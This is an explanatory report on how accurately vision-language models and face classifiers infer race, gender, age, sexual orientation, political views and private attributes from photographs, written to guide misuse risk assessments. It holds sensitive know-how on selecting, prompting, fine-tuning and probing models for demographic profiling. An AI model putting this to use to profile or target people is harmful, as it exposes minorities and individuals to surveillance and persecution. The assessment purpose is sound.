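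Some diffusion models almost never chose certain labels. With the tight crop, MMaDA-MixCoT labeled no Latino or Southeast Asian faces correctly. LaViDa-LLaDA correctly labeled one of the 284 Latino faces and three of the 284 Southeast Asian faces. Refusals did not cause these errors, because the diffusion models always answered with one of the seven labels.

A model that scores near zero on a group can still be used to find its members. LaViDa-Dream labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian when given the tight crop. Someone who wanted to pick out Asian people in general could use its "East Asian" label to find most members of both groups. A test report should therefore include the wrong labels as well as the share of right ones.

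Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that ambiguity in FairFace's perceived labels cannot explain failures on this scale, because ambiguity alone should have led both LaViDa models to make similar mistakes. The two models share an image encoder and a training procedure but contain different language models, and their mistakes differed. With the tight crop, LaViDa-Dream classified 63% of Latino faces as East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA classified 37% of them as Indian and 24% as White.

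The order of the options may also explain LaViDa-Dream's pattern, since "East Asian" was option A in the race question and a model that favoured the first option would produce the same pattern. However, reversing the options in the same study's multiple-choice tests on birds and dogs usually changed accuracy by no more than three points, which is evidence against a strong preference for the first option. An assessor can check for this preference by shuffling the options for each picture.

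People also find some of these categories hard to tell apart. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) showed 300 computer-generated faces to 19 volunteers and asked for their first impression of each person's race. The volunteers agreed with the intended label for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. They often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another, and they called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern.

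Wei and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that no classifier could reliably separate these three groups by sight. They took the race named in the image generator's prompt as the correct label, so some of the confusion may come from generators that draw these groups alike. On real photographs, InternVL2.5 matched 58% of the Middle Eastern labels, four times the chance level. That is too unreliable for decisions about individuals, but it would still make searching a large archive more productive.

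### Gender and age

Gender is much easier for these models to classify than race. With the loose crop, all nine models that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested matched between 94% and 97% of FairFace's binary gender labels, against a chance level of 50%. With the tight crop, some models made far more mistakes on one gender. MMaDA-MixCoT correctly classified 69% of the women and 92% of the men. LaViDa-Dream made more mistakes on men, correctly classifying 97% of the women and 83% of the men. The loose crop nearly eliminated MMaDA-MixCoT's gap and more than halved LaViDa-Dream's.

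CLIP does about as well without any training on gender labels. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues tested three versions on whole faces from Adience, a collection of smartphone pictures from Flickr, and found overall accuracies of 92.17%, 94.06% and 95.54%. The best version correctly classified 97.6% of the men and 93.7% of the women. Their results for the eye region alone were much weaker. Adjusting the cut-off between male and female improved those results a great deal, but raised the best whole-face accuracy only to 95.87%.

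These scores apply to people who face the camera. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues kept only the frontal pictures, fewer than half of Adience's 26,580, to imitate selfies. The scores are therefore relevant to profile photographs on a dating site, but they provide little evidence about people photographed from the side or above.

Age is harder to classify than race or gender. FaceXBench contains four-option multiple-choice questions about age, race, gender and other properties of faces. InternVL2-76B, which had the best combined score on age, race and gender among the 26 open models, answered 52.8% of the age questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for race and 90.2% for gender. Random answers scored between 24% and 26%.

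FaceXBench's scores can differ from the share of faces that a model classifies correctly, because some questions show several pictures and ask, for example, how many of the people are in their thirties. A model can classify every face correctly and still miscount, or make two mistakes that cancel out and still get the right number. Models generally did worse on questions with several pictures. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how well one of them would classify a folder of photographs.

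LLaVA-OneVision's score on race rose from 34.4% with 0.5 billion parameters to 61.0% with 7 billion and 67.8% with 72 billion. Its scores on gender at the same sizes were 47.4%, 81.0% and 82.4%. Most of the improvement came by 7 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good consumer graphics card. Someone misusing the model would therefore gain little on these attributes by paying for the hardware that the largest version needs.

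An age test also has to use the age boundary relevant to the harm. FairFace puts ages 10 to 19 in one band, so even a perfect score on its bands would not show whether a model can separate children from adults. When models choose the wrong band, they mostly choose a neighbouring one, as Wei and colleagues found for the FairFace classifier. Such errors matter little for an estimate of an audience's average age, but if someone uses the model to find minors, the errors around age 18 are the ones that matter. A test for that use needs many pictures of people close to 18, labelled with their true ages.

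### Crops, picture quality and wording

Accuracy can change a lot for particular groups even when the average barely moves. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas switched from the tight to the loose crop, LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy on race rose by 3 points, but its accuracy rose by 27 points on Latino faces and fell by 18 on White faces. MMaDA-MixCoT gained less than one point overall, although its accuracy on East Asian faces rose from 7% to 32%.

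Atabuzzaman and Thomas take the rise for East Asian faces as a sign that the model relies on the background. A street sign or a style of building could suggest a region. But the rise could also occur because a loose crop shows the hair, the outline of the head and the clothing, or because it looks more like the ordinary photographs these models were trained on. An assessor could separate these explanations by blurring the background and leaving the whole person visible. The distinction matters for misuse because a model that relies on the background would lose much of its accuracy on a minority living in the same city as everyone else.

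The tests also cover only part of the range of picture quality. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues scaled the Adience faces so that the eyes were 105 pixels apart, then shrank the pictures. Halving the size barely reduced accuracy. At a quarter of the size, with about 26 pixels between the eyes, CLIP still classified women more accurately from whole faces than it had from full-size pictures of their eyes. This is weak evidence of good accuracy, because CLIP had done badly on women's eyes.

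Shrinking a sharp portrait also fails to reproduce much of what makes surveillance footage difficult, such as motion blur, darkness, steep angles and heavy compression. None of the accuracy figures here comes from a street camera. They are directly relevant to the misuse of profile photographs but only loosely relevant to police scanning a crowd.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of model. When Narayan and colleagues asked three open models to reason step by step before answering, their combined scores on age, gender and race fell by 20.2 points for Phi-3.5-Vision, 13.7 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 3.0 for InternVL2-8B. Adding a short description of the task lowered the scores by 2.4 to 5.0 points.

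The score from any single wording is therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model. An assessor should try several wordings, choose the best on one set of pictures and report its score on another. Using the same pictures for both would favor wordings that did well by luck.

Scores also depend on the number of categories. Wei and colleagues tested the dedicated classifier DeepFace on portraits with five race categories, and it scored 70.0%. When they merged Indian and Latino into one category, the same classifier scored 79.7%. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less capable by merging or splitting groups.

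FaceXBench shows why refusals need their own count: it treats them as wrong answers. The open model Chameleon-7B scored 5.8% on race and 9.2% on gender, far below the 25% or so that random choices would earn. A model that simply couldn't judge faces would score close to chance, so Chameleon-7B must often have given no usable answer. The relation is:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on the answered questions

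If a model answers 40% of the questions and gets 90% of those right, it scores 36%, which looks like weak ability. But anyone who gets it to answer the rest may have a classifier that is right 90% of the time. That figure is only an estimate of the model's hidden ability, because the questions it answered could be easier than the ones it did not.

### Dedicated classifiers and further training

Dedicated classifiers are one baseline for judging what an open model adds, and their accuracy varies widely. Wei and colleagues needed a tool to label computer-generated faces, so they compared the FairFace classifier with two other free tools, DeepFace and InsightFace. The table shows accuracy in per cent on real photographs and on 40,000 generated faces. InsightFace does not output race.

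| Test | FairFace | DeepFace | InsightFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five age bands, 7,591 photographs | 73.2 | 55.3 | 43.4 |
| Gender, 739 photographs | 97.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Five races, 739 photographs | 86.6 | 70.0 | – |
| Five age bands, generated faces | 70.7 | 37.3 | 39.8 |
| Gender, generated faces | 99.2 | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| Five races, generated faces | 78.9 | 75.8 | – |

The FairFace classifier did best in every comparison, so an assessor who used DeepFace as the baseline would overstate how much a new general model adds. Two further age results are uncertain because the main text of Wei and colleagues' study conflicts with its supplement. The supplement lists the FairFace classifier at 86.2% on the FG-NET collection and 71.8% on FACES, but the main text lists about 86% for FACES.

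General models classify gender almost as accurately as the best dedicated ones. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues list classifiers that other researchers published between 2019 and 2024 and tested on Adience. These classifiers, nearly all trained on labelled faces, were between 85.3% and 97.6% accurate. CLIP reached 95.5% without such training, near the top of that range. The studies did not all use the same Adience pictures, so differences of a point or two mean little.

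Accuracy on race depends on how hard the categories are to tell apart. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 1,832 generated faces, using only White, Black, Asian and Indian as race categories. The FairFace classifier matched the intended race 95.7% of the time, zero-shot CLIP 95.3% and DeepFace 87.7%. On gender, CLIP reached 99.9% and the FairFace classifier 99.7%.

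This suggests that CLIP classifies race about as well as a dedicated classifier, but the test was easy and may have favoured CLIP. It left out the Latino and Middle Eastern categories because they are often confused with others. The faces came from two image generators that are both partly guided by CLIP's own text encoder, so a generated face of an Indian woman, for example, may be easier for CLIP to recognise. In Radford and colleagues' earlier test on real photographs, zero-shot CLIP matched FairFace's White label far less often.

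Open weights let anyone train a general model further, which can improve it. AlDahoul and colleagues trained PaliGemma, an open model from Google, on FairFace to recognise race, gender and age group. The retrained model reached 81.1% on race and 95.8% on gender, better than the original PaliGemma and the other vision-language models in their study. The race figure is well above InternVL2.5's 69%, but measuring how much of the difference comes from the training would require a test with identical pictures, crops and categories.

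Training on faces does not always have this effect. For *FaceLLM*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) told ChatGPT the race, gender and age group of each person in 10,954 FairFace pictures and had it write 87,632 answers to questions about the pictures. They trained three sizes of the open model InternVL3 on these answers and tested them on FaceXBench. For age, gender and race combined, the largest model's score rose from 70.73% to 71.40%, the middle one's stayed at 65.20% and the smallest one's fell from 42.53% to 40.67%.

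The difference between the two studies may come from how the models were trained. Most of the answers ChatGPT wrote were about other things, such as skin texture, lighting and pose. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also left the image encoder unchanged. FaceXBench takes some of its questions from FairFace, so a few test pictures may have appeared in the training data. Any overlap would make even the small gain look too large.

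Before deciding whether to release a model, an assessor should test both the unmodified model and a copy trained on labelled faces for the chosen scenario. If the trained copy does no better than an older open model with the same training, the new release adds little for anyone who can train a model, though it may still help people who can only write prompts.

### How current the tests are

Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 audit of CLIP examined one early model, so its error rates cannot replace testing a model released in 2026. Its lesson about label lists still holds, and assessors can still use CLIP as a fixed, older baseline for a new model.

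The newest open models in the more recent tests, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Dream-VL, also date from 2025 or earlier. Open models have improved quickly since then, and the successors to these models may recognise faces better. They may also answer questions about race less often, if their developers trained them to decline. We can't tell from the published results which effect is larger, so anyone assessing a current model has to run the test on it.

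### From accuracy to people selected

To see what a score would mean for a population, an assessor needs two separate rates. Sensitivity is the share of group members that the model flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together with the base rate, they determine the precision:

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·(1 − c))

Here b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The numerator is the share of the population that belongs to the group and that the model flags. The denominator adds the share outside the group that the model flags by mistake. The table applies the formula to an imaginary city of 1,000,000 people, with a sensitivity of 90% throughout.

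| Group's share of the city | Specificity | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 30% | 95% | 270,000 | 35,000 | 89% |

In the first row, the model classifies 95% of the city's residents correctly, but 85% of the people it flags do not belong to the group, because non-members outnumber members by 99 to 1. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since a program that flagged nobody would classify 99% of the residents correctly.

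The model's errors harm the 49,500 people it wrongly flags. If police act on the alarms, these people face being stopped and questioned because the model mistook them for someone else. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would prevent 48,510 of these errors.

Higher specificity spares none of the 9,000 members whom the model correctly identifies. Its errors protect only the 1,000 members it misses. Correct classifications harm the members, so a more accurate model makes the persecution easier to carry out. At the lower specificity, police have to check 6.5 people for each member they find. At the higher one they check 1.1, so the same number of officers can pursue far more of the group.

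The model is no better in the last row than in the first, but its precision is also high there because the group is larger and the model flags 270,000 of its members. A warning that a classifier "doesn't work" because most of its alarms are false may therefore be right in a city where the minority is small but wrong in a region where it makes up a third of the population.

A model's specificity for one group depends on which other groups live in the city. In Atabuzzaman and Thomas's tests with the tight crop, LaViDa-Dream recognised 98% of East Asian faces, but it also labelled 34% of White faces and 11% of Black faces as East Asian. At these rates, in a city of one million people where 1% are East Asian, the model would wrongly flag about 337,000 people if everyone else were White, or about 109,000 if everyone else were Black. An assessor should therefore calculate the error rate from the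 population in the scenario, not from a test set with equal numbers of every group.

Repeated exposure adds further errors. With a specificity of 95%, a person outside the group has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm each time they pass a camera. If the errors were independent, someone who passed ten cameras would have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. But the same face tends to cause the same mistake, so the false alarms would be concentrated on a smaller number of people whose faces the model repeatedly misclassifies.

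A test needs many pictures to support a claim of very high specificity. If a model makes no mistakes on n people outside the group, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 pictures of people outside the group, with no false alarms. Atabuzzaman and Thomas's set contains 1,704 faces outside any one race, so even a flawless result would be compatible with an error rate of 0.18%, or about 1,700 people wrongly flagged in the imaginary city.

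## Inferring traits that are not visible in the image

Age, gender and race usually leave some trace in a face that an observer can see. Models can also guess at traits that nobody could simply read off a picture, such as income, sexual orientation or political views. The clues for such a guess come from three kinds of source:

- **Surroundings and possessions**, such as a team logo on a bedroom wall.
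- **Self-presentation**, meaning what people choose to show, such as makeup, hairstyle, pose and which photograph they post.
- **Bodily features** that other people cannot readily interpret, such as slight differences in the proportions of the jaw or patterns in an X-ray.

The kind of clue affects who can make the inference and who can avoid it. A vision-language model already has the general knowledge needed to recognise a logo, but linking jaw proportions to political views requires a classifier trained on labelled faces. Jaw proportions are also much harder to hide than a logo, which people can crop out of a photograph.

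### Surroundings and possessions

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, ran the first systematic test of this ability on pictures that mostly show no people. They collected photographs posted under pseudonyms on Reddit and labelled the posters' personal attributes themselves, using only the image and web searches. They then read each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, fewer than 10% of them from pictures showing any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection.

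In one picture of a student's room, GPT-4V, a hosted OpenAI model, recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and inferred that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin.

Seven models each answered a separate question about every label. The table gives the share of labels they matched, in per cent.

| Model | Access | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Hosted | 77.6 |
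| CogAgent-VQA | Open weights | 66.4 |
| Idefics 80B | Open weights | 65.7 |
| Gemini-Pro | Hosted | 60.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Open weights | 59.4 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus | Open weights | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Open weights | 53.3 |

This order closely follows the models' ranking on MMMU, a general test of visual understanding and reasoning. Seven models are too few to establish a precise relationship, but *PriMobiBench* (2026), a later study of phone screenshots, found similar evidence. In that study, a model's general strength mattered more for attributes it had to infer than for those written on the screen. The open models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so current open models probably do better.

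The average hides large differences between attributes, again in per cent:

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5 | 80.5 | 52.3 |
| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0 | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| Place of the photograph | 92 | 79.3 | 63.0 | 87.0 |
| Education | 36 | 77.8 | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Age | 82 | 74.4 | 67.1 | 56.1 |
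| Marital status | 26 | 69.2 | 61.5 | 26.9 |
| Income | 82 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 46.3 |

In the scores for places, an answer counts as correct even if it names only the right country. When the label was more specific and the answer had to match it, GPT-4V's score fell to 58.4% for residence and 34.8% for the place of the photograph. Letting the model choose parts of the picture to enlarge raised these scores by 6.5 and 4.3 points. The score for marital status is based on only 26 labels, so its margin of error is about 18 points.

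All these figures measure agreement with a human investigator on pictures where the investigator had already found a clue. Many photographs of kitchens contain no clue, so GPT-4V's 77.6% doesn't mean it could profile 78% of the people who post them. The check against comments removed only the labels that the comments contradicted, so some of the remaining labels may be wrong. Tömekçe and colleagues left out race for ethical reasons, so the test provides no evidence on whether a model can infer it from a living room.

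CogAgent-VQA, the best open model, trailed GPT-4V by about 12 points on pictures without people, where it had to reason from objects, and by 7 on the few that showed part of a person. Its score also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It matched 66.4% of the labels with a simple prompt and 55.2% with the detailed one that suited GPT-4V.

Even a mediocre model can be useful to someone searching a large collection, because it is fast and cheap. In a study by Tömekçe and colleagues, labelling the pictures by hand took about 40 hours, worth $1,400 at their university's rates. GPT-4V processed them in five minutes for $12.

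### Profiles from many photographs

Ten pictures can show where someone rides their bicycle, with whom and on which days, while a single picture may show only that they own one. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called PAPI to test this kind of profiling. They recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each supplied ten photographs and reported 12 facts about themselves. These included age, region, health, income, occupation and psychological traits such as personality type.

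HolmesEye uses a vision-language model and a language model to build a profile from a set of photographs. The vision-language model describes each photograph, then compares the photographs in groups of three. The language model combines the results into a first profile and generates questions about anything still missing. The vision-language model re-examines all the photographs to answer these questions, and the language model writes the final profile.

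With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model, this procedure scored 90.5% on average, compared with 79.7% when the model was given all ten pictures and one carefully written prompt. Fifty human participants, who could use search engines, averaged 75.5% on a sample of 50 profiles. They took about 11.5 minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took less than 3.5 minutes.

These percentages are more generous than ordinary accuracy because they include partial credit. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each guess, including its own, by how similar it was to the truth. Guesses about attributes such as income level earned more credit the closer they came to the true value. Liu and colleagues had also asked the volunteers to choose photographs that subtly reflected their attributes, which makes profiling easier than with a random selection from someone's phone.

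The open models gained less from HolmesEye, which raised QwQ-32B from 70.3% to 78.5% and Llama-13B from 69.1% to 76.3%. Both then scored slightly above the hosted GPT-4o with a single prompt. However, QwQ-32B's developer released it as a text-only model, and the study's description of its set-up does not include how the model processed photographs. These two results are weak evidence until someone repeats the test with a clearly specified open vision-language model.

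A successor from June 2026 tests profiling across social media posts, using captions as well as pictures. For *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 50 fictional users with 500 posts and 1,569 images. The 28 attributes in each profile include religion, political tendency and sexual orientation, which PAPI lacks. The score gives more weight to sensitive facts and more credit to specific answers:

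PES = Σ g_j · s_j / Σ s_j

The Privacy Exposure Score (PES) averages how specifically a model identifies each exposed attribute, weighted by the attribute's sensitivity. For attribute j, g_j runs from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully specific correct one, and s_j is the attribute's sensitivity from 1 to 5. In an invented example, a model finds the right city but not the street of a home address (g = 0.5, s = 4) and correctly names a favourite food (g = 1, s = 1). Ordinary accuracy would be 100% if both answers counted as correct, but the PES is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6.

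HolmesEye scored 0.38 on this test, and a single model with search and map tools scored 0.44. A new system called Argus, which keeps uncertain guesses and checks them against later posts, scored 0.55. It gained most on facts that required clues from several posts, where it scored 0.56 and the single model scored 0.39. Without its checking step, Argus got more attributes at least partly right (74%, up from 71%), but its PES fell to 0.50 because more of its answers were vague or concerned less sensitive facts.

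The test is safe to share because its users are fictional, but this also limits what it shows about real people, who don't plant solvable clues. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented the profiles and planned the clues, and it was also one of the models Argus used to find those clues. The 0.55 is a combined score for all the exposed attributes, so it doesn't measure how well Argus inferred sexual orientation or religion in particular.

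*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on open models. It tested how well models link scattered clues to one person, using 40 invented people with ten images each and questions such as whether two images concerned the same person. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model, averaged 0.874, ahead of the best hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.825. A version of Qwen3-VL with only 4 billion parameters scored 0.871. Some hosted models scored lower partly because they refused to answer. The test concerns identity more than group membership, but an open model that can connect a face, a ticket and an address can do much of what demographic profiling requires.

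### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

The best-known claim about inferring invisible traits comes from *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (2018), by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. They used 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people from an American dating site and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners they sought. Everyone in the sample was white, and it contained equal numbers of gay and heterosexual people.

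Wang and Kosinski did not ask a general model for its opinion. They ran the photographs through a network built for face recognition and trained a probe on its embeddings. The abstract, reproduced in pzwiki's *Deep Neural Networks can detect sexual orientation from faces*, gives these results in per cent:

| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph per person | 81 | 71 |
| Classifier, five photographs per person | 91 | 83 |
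| Human judges | 61 | 54 |

#### Choosing between two people

The 81% is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that the classifier gives the gay man the higher score when one gay man and one heterosexual man are picked at random. Random guessing gives 50%. The figure is easy to misread as the share of men whom the classifier labelled correctly.

*Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, an article from The Economist, notes that the 91% applies only when one of the two men is known to be gay. Someone looking at a single profile has no such guarantee, so they must choose a score above which they will call a person gay. Most of the people they judge will be heterosexual.

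Wang and Kosinski applied a classifier with an AUC of 91% to five photographs of each of 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay. Only 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores were gay, because the base rate was low, and the other 23 gay men were missed. However, nine of the ten men with the highest scores were gay. A blackmailer who needs only a few victims could therefore find them with a classifier that would be useless for screening everyone.

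#### What the classifier was detecting

Wang and Kosinski reported that the classifier used both fixed features, such as nose shape, and changeable ones, such as grooming. They linked the fixed features to a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Critics objected that people choose the pose, lighting and clothes in their dating-site photographs to appeal to the partners they want, so a classifier can learn the customs of two groups without finding any difference in their bodies.

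Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell tested this explanation in a 2018 essay, *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and heterosexual people differed in how often they wore makeup, glasses or facial hair. They also argued that camera angle could explain apparent differences in face shape, since the height of the camera changes how large a nose or jaw looks.

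In 2019 John Leuner repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from dating websites. A classifier of the same type reached 68% for men and 77% for women. Its predictions held up when the same people changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or head angle, which counts against the simplest versions of the critics' explanation. But Leuner also trained a classifier on faces so blurred that little except colour and brightness remained. It still reached 63% for men and 72% for women, which means that much of the signal did not require facial detail.

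A second replication is Dawei Wang's 2022 study, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Yilun Wang list both this study and Leuner's as successful replications. Both do replicate the finding that dating photographs contain information about orientation. Neither establishes that this information comes from bone structure, and Leuner explicitly left open how much came from the face and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

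Models can also reproduce stereotypes without information about anyone's orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two hosted models to make computer-generated faces look "gay" or "straight". The models mostly refused to guess orientation, but they made these edits, and classifiers distinguished the two sets of edited pictures 83% to 88% of the time, where chance is 50%. The people in the pictures do not exist, so this accuracy shows only that the models drew on consistent stereotypes. Hair accounted for nearly half of what one classifier relied on in feminine-looking faces and about a quarter in masculine-looking ones.

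The cause of the signal matters less for privacy than for biology. A relative who runs a classifier on someone's dating profile gets the same answer whether the classifier relies on jaw shape or haircut. But the cause affects where else the classifier would work. If it has learned how people pose for potential partners, it may fail on passport photographs and street footage, or in a country with different fashions.

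#### Publication as a warning

LGBT organisations in the United States called the study junk science and dangerous. Wang and Kosinski replied that they had not built a new tool but had combined a freely available network with standard methods, as governments and companies could already do. They believed that the people at risk should know. The published abstract, which *Computerized Gaydar* (2018) discusses, ends by calling the findings a threat to the privacy and safety of gay men and women.

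This defence is strongest on capability, because the method was ordinary, and weaker on accuracy. A warning that computers can detect gay people may persuade an official to trust such a system, and the AUC figures make it sound more reliable than it would be in use. Wang and Kosinski's example of 1,000 men corrects that impression, but headlines mostly used the 81% and 91% figures.

### Political orientation under laboratory conditions

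Kosinski later turned to political views in a 2021 study that used about a million profile pictures and distinguished liberals from conservatives in 72% of pairs. Profile pictures, like dating photographs, can reflect how people choose to present themselves. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023) addressed this more directly by analysing faces photographed under strictly controlled conditions.

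The 591 participants, recruited at a private American university, wore identical black T-shirts. They removed jewellery and makeup, shaved off any facial hair and pulled back their hair. They faced the camera with a neutral expression, and the researchers cropped the pictures tightly around the face. The researchers scored each participant from conservative to liberal using five questions about their voting and political attitudes.

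A face recognition network turned each picture into an embedding of 256 numbers. Kosinski and colleagues first predicted each person's political score from age, gender and ethnicity, and subtracted that prediction from the actual score. They then trained a linear model to predict the remainder from the embeddings. Each person's prediction came from a model trained on everyone else. The table gives the correlation r between predictions and self-reported views, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

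| Basis of the prediction | Faces | r |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity only | 591 | 0.23 |
| Face, after subtracting the effect of those three | 591 | 0.22 |
| Face together with those three | 591 | 0.31 |
| One human rater | 591 | 0.02 |
| Average of 11 human raters | 145 | 0.21 |
| Face, for politicians' profile pictures | 3,401 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.22 is small. If the predictions and the true scores both follow a bell curve, the chance of correctly saying which of two random people is more liberal is:

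P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.22 this gives about 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The squared correlation is about 0.05, so the predictions account for roughly 5% of the variation in political scores. The result is statistically solid but would be nearly useless for deciding what a particular person believes.

The comparison with humans is weaker. Kosinski and colleagues report that people did about as well as the algorithm, with r = 0.21. That is the highest value in a noisy series, and it comes from averaging 11 raters on the 145 faces that had enough ratings. The correlation was 0.16 with 12 raters and 0.02 with 13, though only 59 faces had 13 ratings. A single rater did no better than chance. The data are consistent with people collectively detecting a weak signal, but they don't establish that humans match the algorithm.

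The controls make hairstyle, clothing and background unlikely explanations. The researchers masked small areas of the pictures and found that the predictions depended mainly on the eyes, eyebrows, nose bridge and mouth area. Among the 436 participants whom assistants had labelled Caucasian, liberals tended to have slightly smaller lower faces (r = −0.14). Some lifestyle effects could remain, since a face wipe and a headband don't remove the effects of diet, sun exposure or eyebrow shaping. Classifying participants only as Caucasian or not was also a crude control for ethnicity, although the results were similar when the analysis included only Caucasian participants.

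The participants were mostly liberal and had an average age of 22. The pattern also appeared, but more weakly, in the test on politicians from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Politicians are an imperfect check because voters and parties select them partly for their looks.

### Race from medical scans

The strongest evidence of a bodily signal that people cannot see comes from medical imaging. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, as recorded by hospitals, from medical scans. The scans showed no skin colour, hairstyle or clothing, and radiologists know of no obvious sign of race in them.

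The networks nevertheless performed well, including on scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Their AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. These values are far higher than those for political orientation. The labels also came from the patients rather than from observers.

To find the cue the networks were using, Gichoya and colleagues first tested whether known differences between the groups could explain the result. These differences predicted race far less well than the networks did. Body mass index alone had an AUC of 0.55, and the pattern of diseases and breast density each reached 0.61.

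The researchers also tried to remove the cues to race from the images. They covered parts of the scans, reduced the resolution, clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, and filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shapes. The networks could often still identify race, even in X-rays filtered so heavily that a person could no longer tell what they showed. The information seemed to be spread across the image, which would make it hard to remove without damaging what doctors need to see.

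The cause remains unknown, and the result doesn't show that race is a biological category. Recorded race correlates with ancestry, living conditions and medical care, any of which might leave traces in a scan. Differences in how hospitals position patients or process images could also contribute. Testing at other hospitals rules out the quirks of a single site as the explanation, but not practices that many hospitals share.

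The finding has little bearing on surveillance, because people who hold a patient's scan often have the patient's records too. It matters more for assessors, who cannot conclude that images contain no demographic information just because experts see none.

### What a downloaded model can do without further training

These studies support different conclusions about an open vision-language model used as downloaded than about a classifier trained to infer one trait.

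| Inference | Downloaded model, no further training | Classifier trained for the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, age, occupation or location from surroundings | Shown, with accuracy that varies by attribute | Not needed |
| Income from surroundings | Weak: the best model matched half the labels | Not tested |
| Health or personality from ten photographs | Suggested, but with lenient scoring | Not tested |
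| Sexual orientation from a face | Not shown | Shown on dating photographs |
| Political orientation from a face | Not shown | Shown, but very weak in controlled photographs |
| Recorded race from a medical scan | Not shown | Shown, with high accuracy |

An open model may still give an answer where the table is marked "not shown". To measure bias, *VisBias* (2025) asks vision-language models to choose a person's religion and political leaning from their appearance. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP makes social judgements about faces much as people do. Neither result shows that the judgements are true. Testing that would require self-reported labels.

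Training a classifier is also easier than it sounds. The studies of sexual orientation and politics added only a simple model on top of existing face recognition networks, in one case using fewer than 600 labelled people. With open weights, anyone can extract the embeddings needed to try the same with a general model. The labels are harder to get, but Wang and Kosinski took theirs from dating profiles. An assessment of traits like these therefore needs a probe trained on photographs from people who have agreed to that use.

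## Testing what a model will say as well as what it can infer

A vision-language model can decline to name a person's race even though its embeddings separate racial groups well. It can also mention someone's gender in a description when nobody asked. Willingness is how readily a model states an attribute, while capability is how accurately someone could infer the attribute with the model's help. A test of willingness can be badly wrong about capability, so an assessor needs three separate measurements:

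- Answers to direct questions. The assessor asks for the attribute and records how often the model declines, and how often it is right when it answers.
- Unprompted disclosure, which is the mention of a demographic attribute in reply to a question that did not ask for it. The assessor requests ordinary descriptions and counts the mentions.
- Information that a probe can recover from the model's embeddings.

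Direct questions test what a user could learn by typing a question and accepting the answer. Descriptions test what someone could find by captioning a whole archive and later searching the captions for "woman" or "Asian". A probe tests what someone could extract with the weights and some programming skill.

Two formulas summarise the answers and descriptions for an attribute such as race:

refusal rate = direct questions about race that the model declines / all direct questions about race

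disclosure rate = descriptions that mention race / all descriptions

The disclosure rate counts mentions whether or not they are correct. A model that called everyone "a young man" would have a disclosure rate of 100% for age and gender even if it could not recognise either. To learn what the descriptions reveal, an assessor also has to check the mentions against labels.

The following example uses invented numbers. A model sees 1,000 portraits, half of them from group A and half from group B.

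| Measurement | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The model declines 950 and answers 50, 45 of them correctly | Refusal rate 95% |
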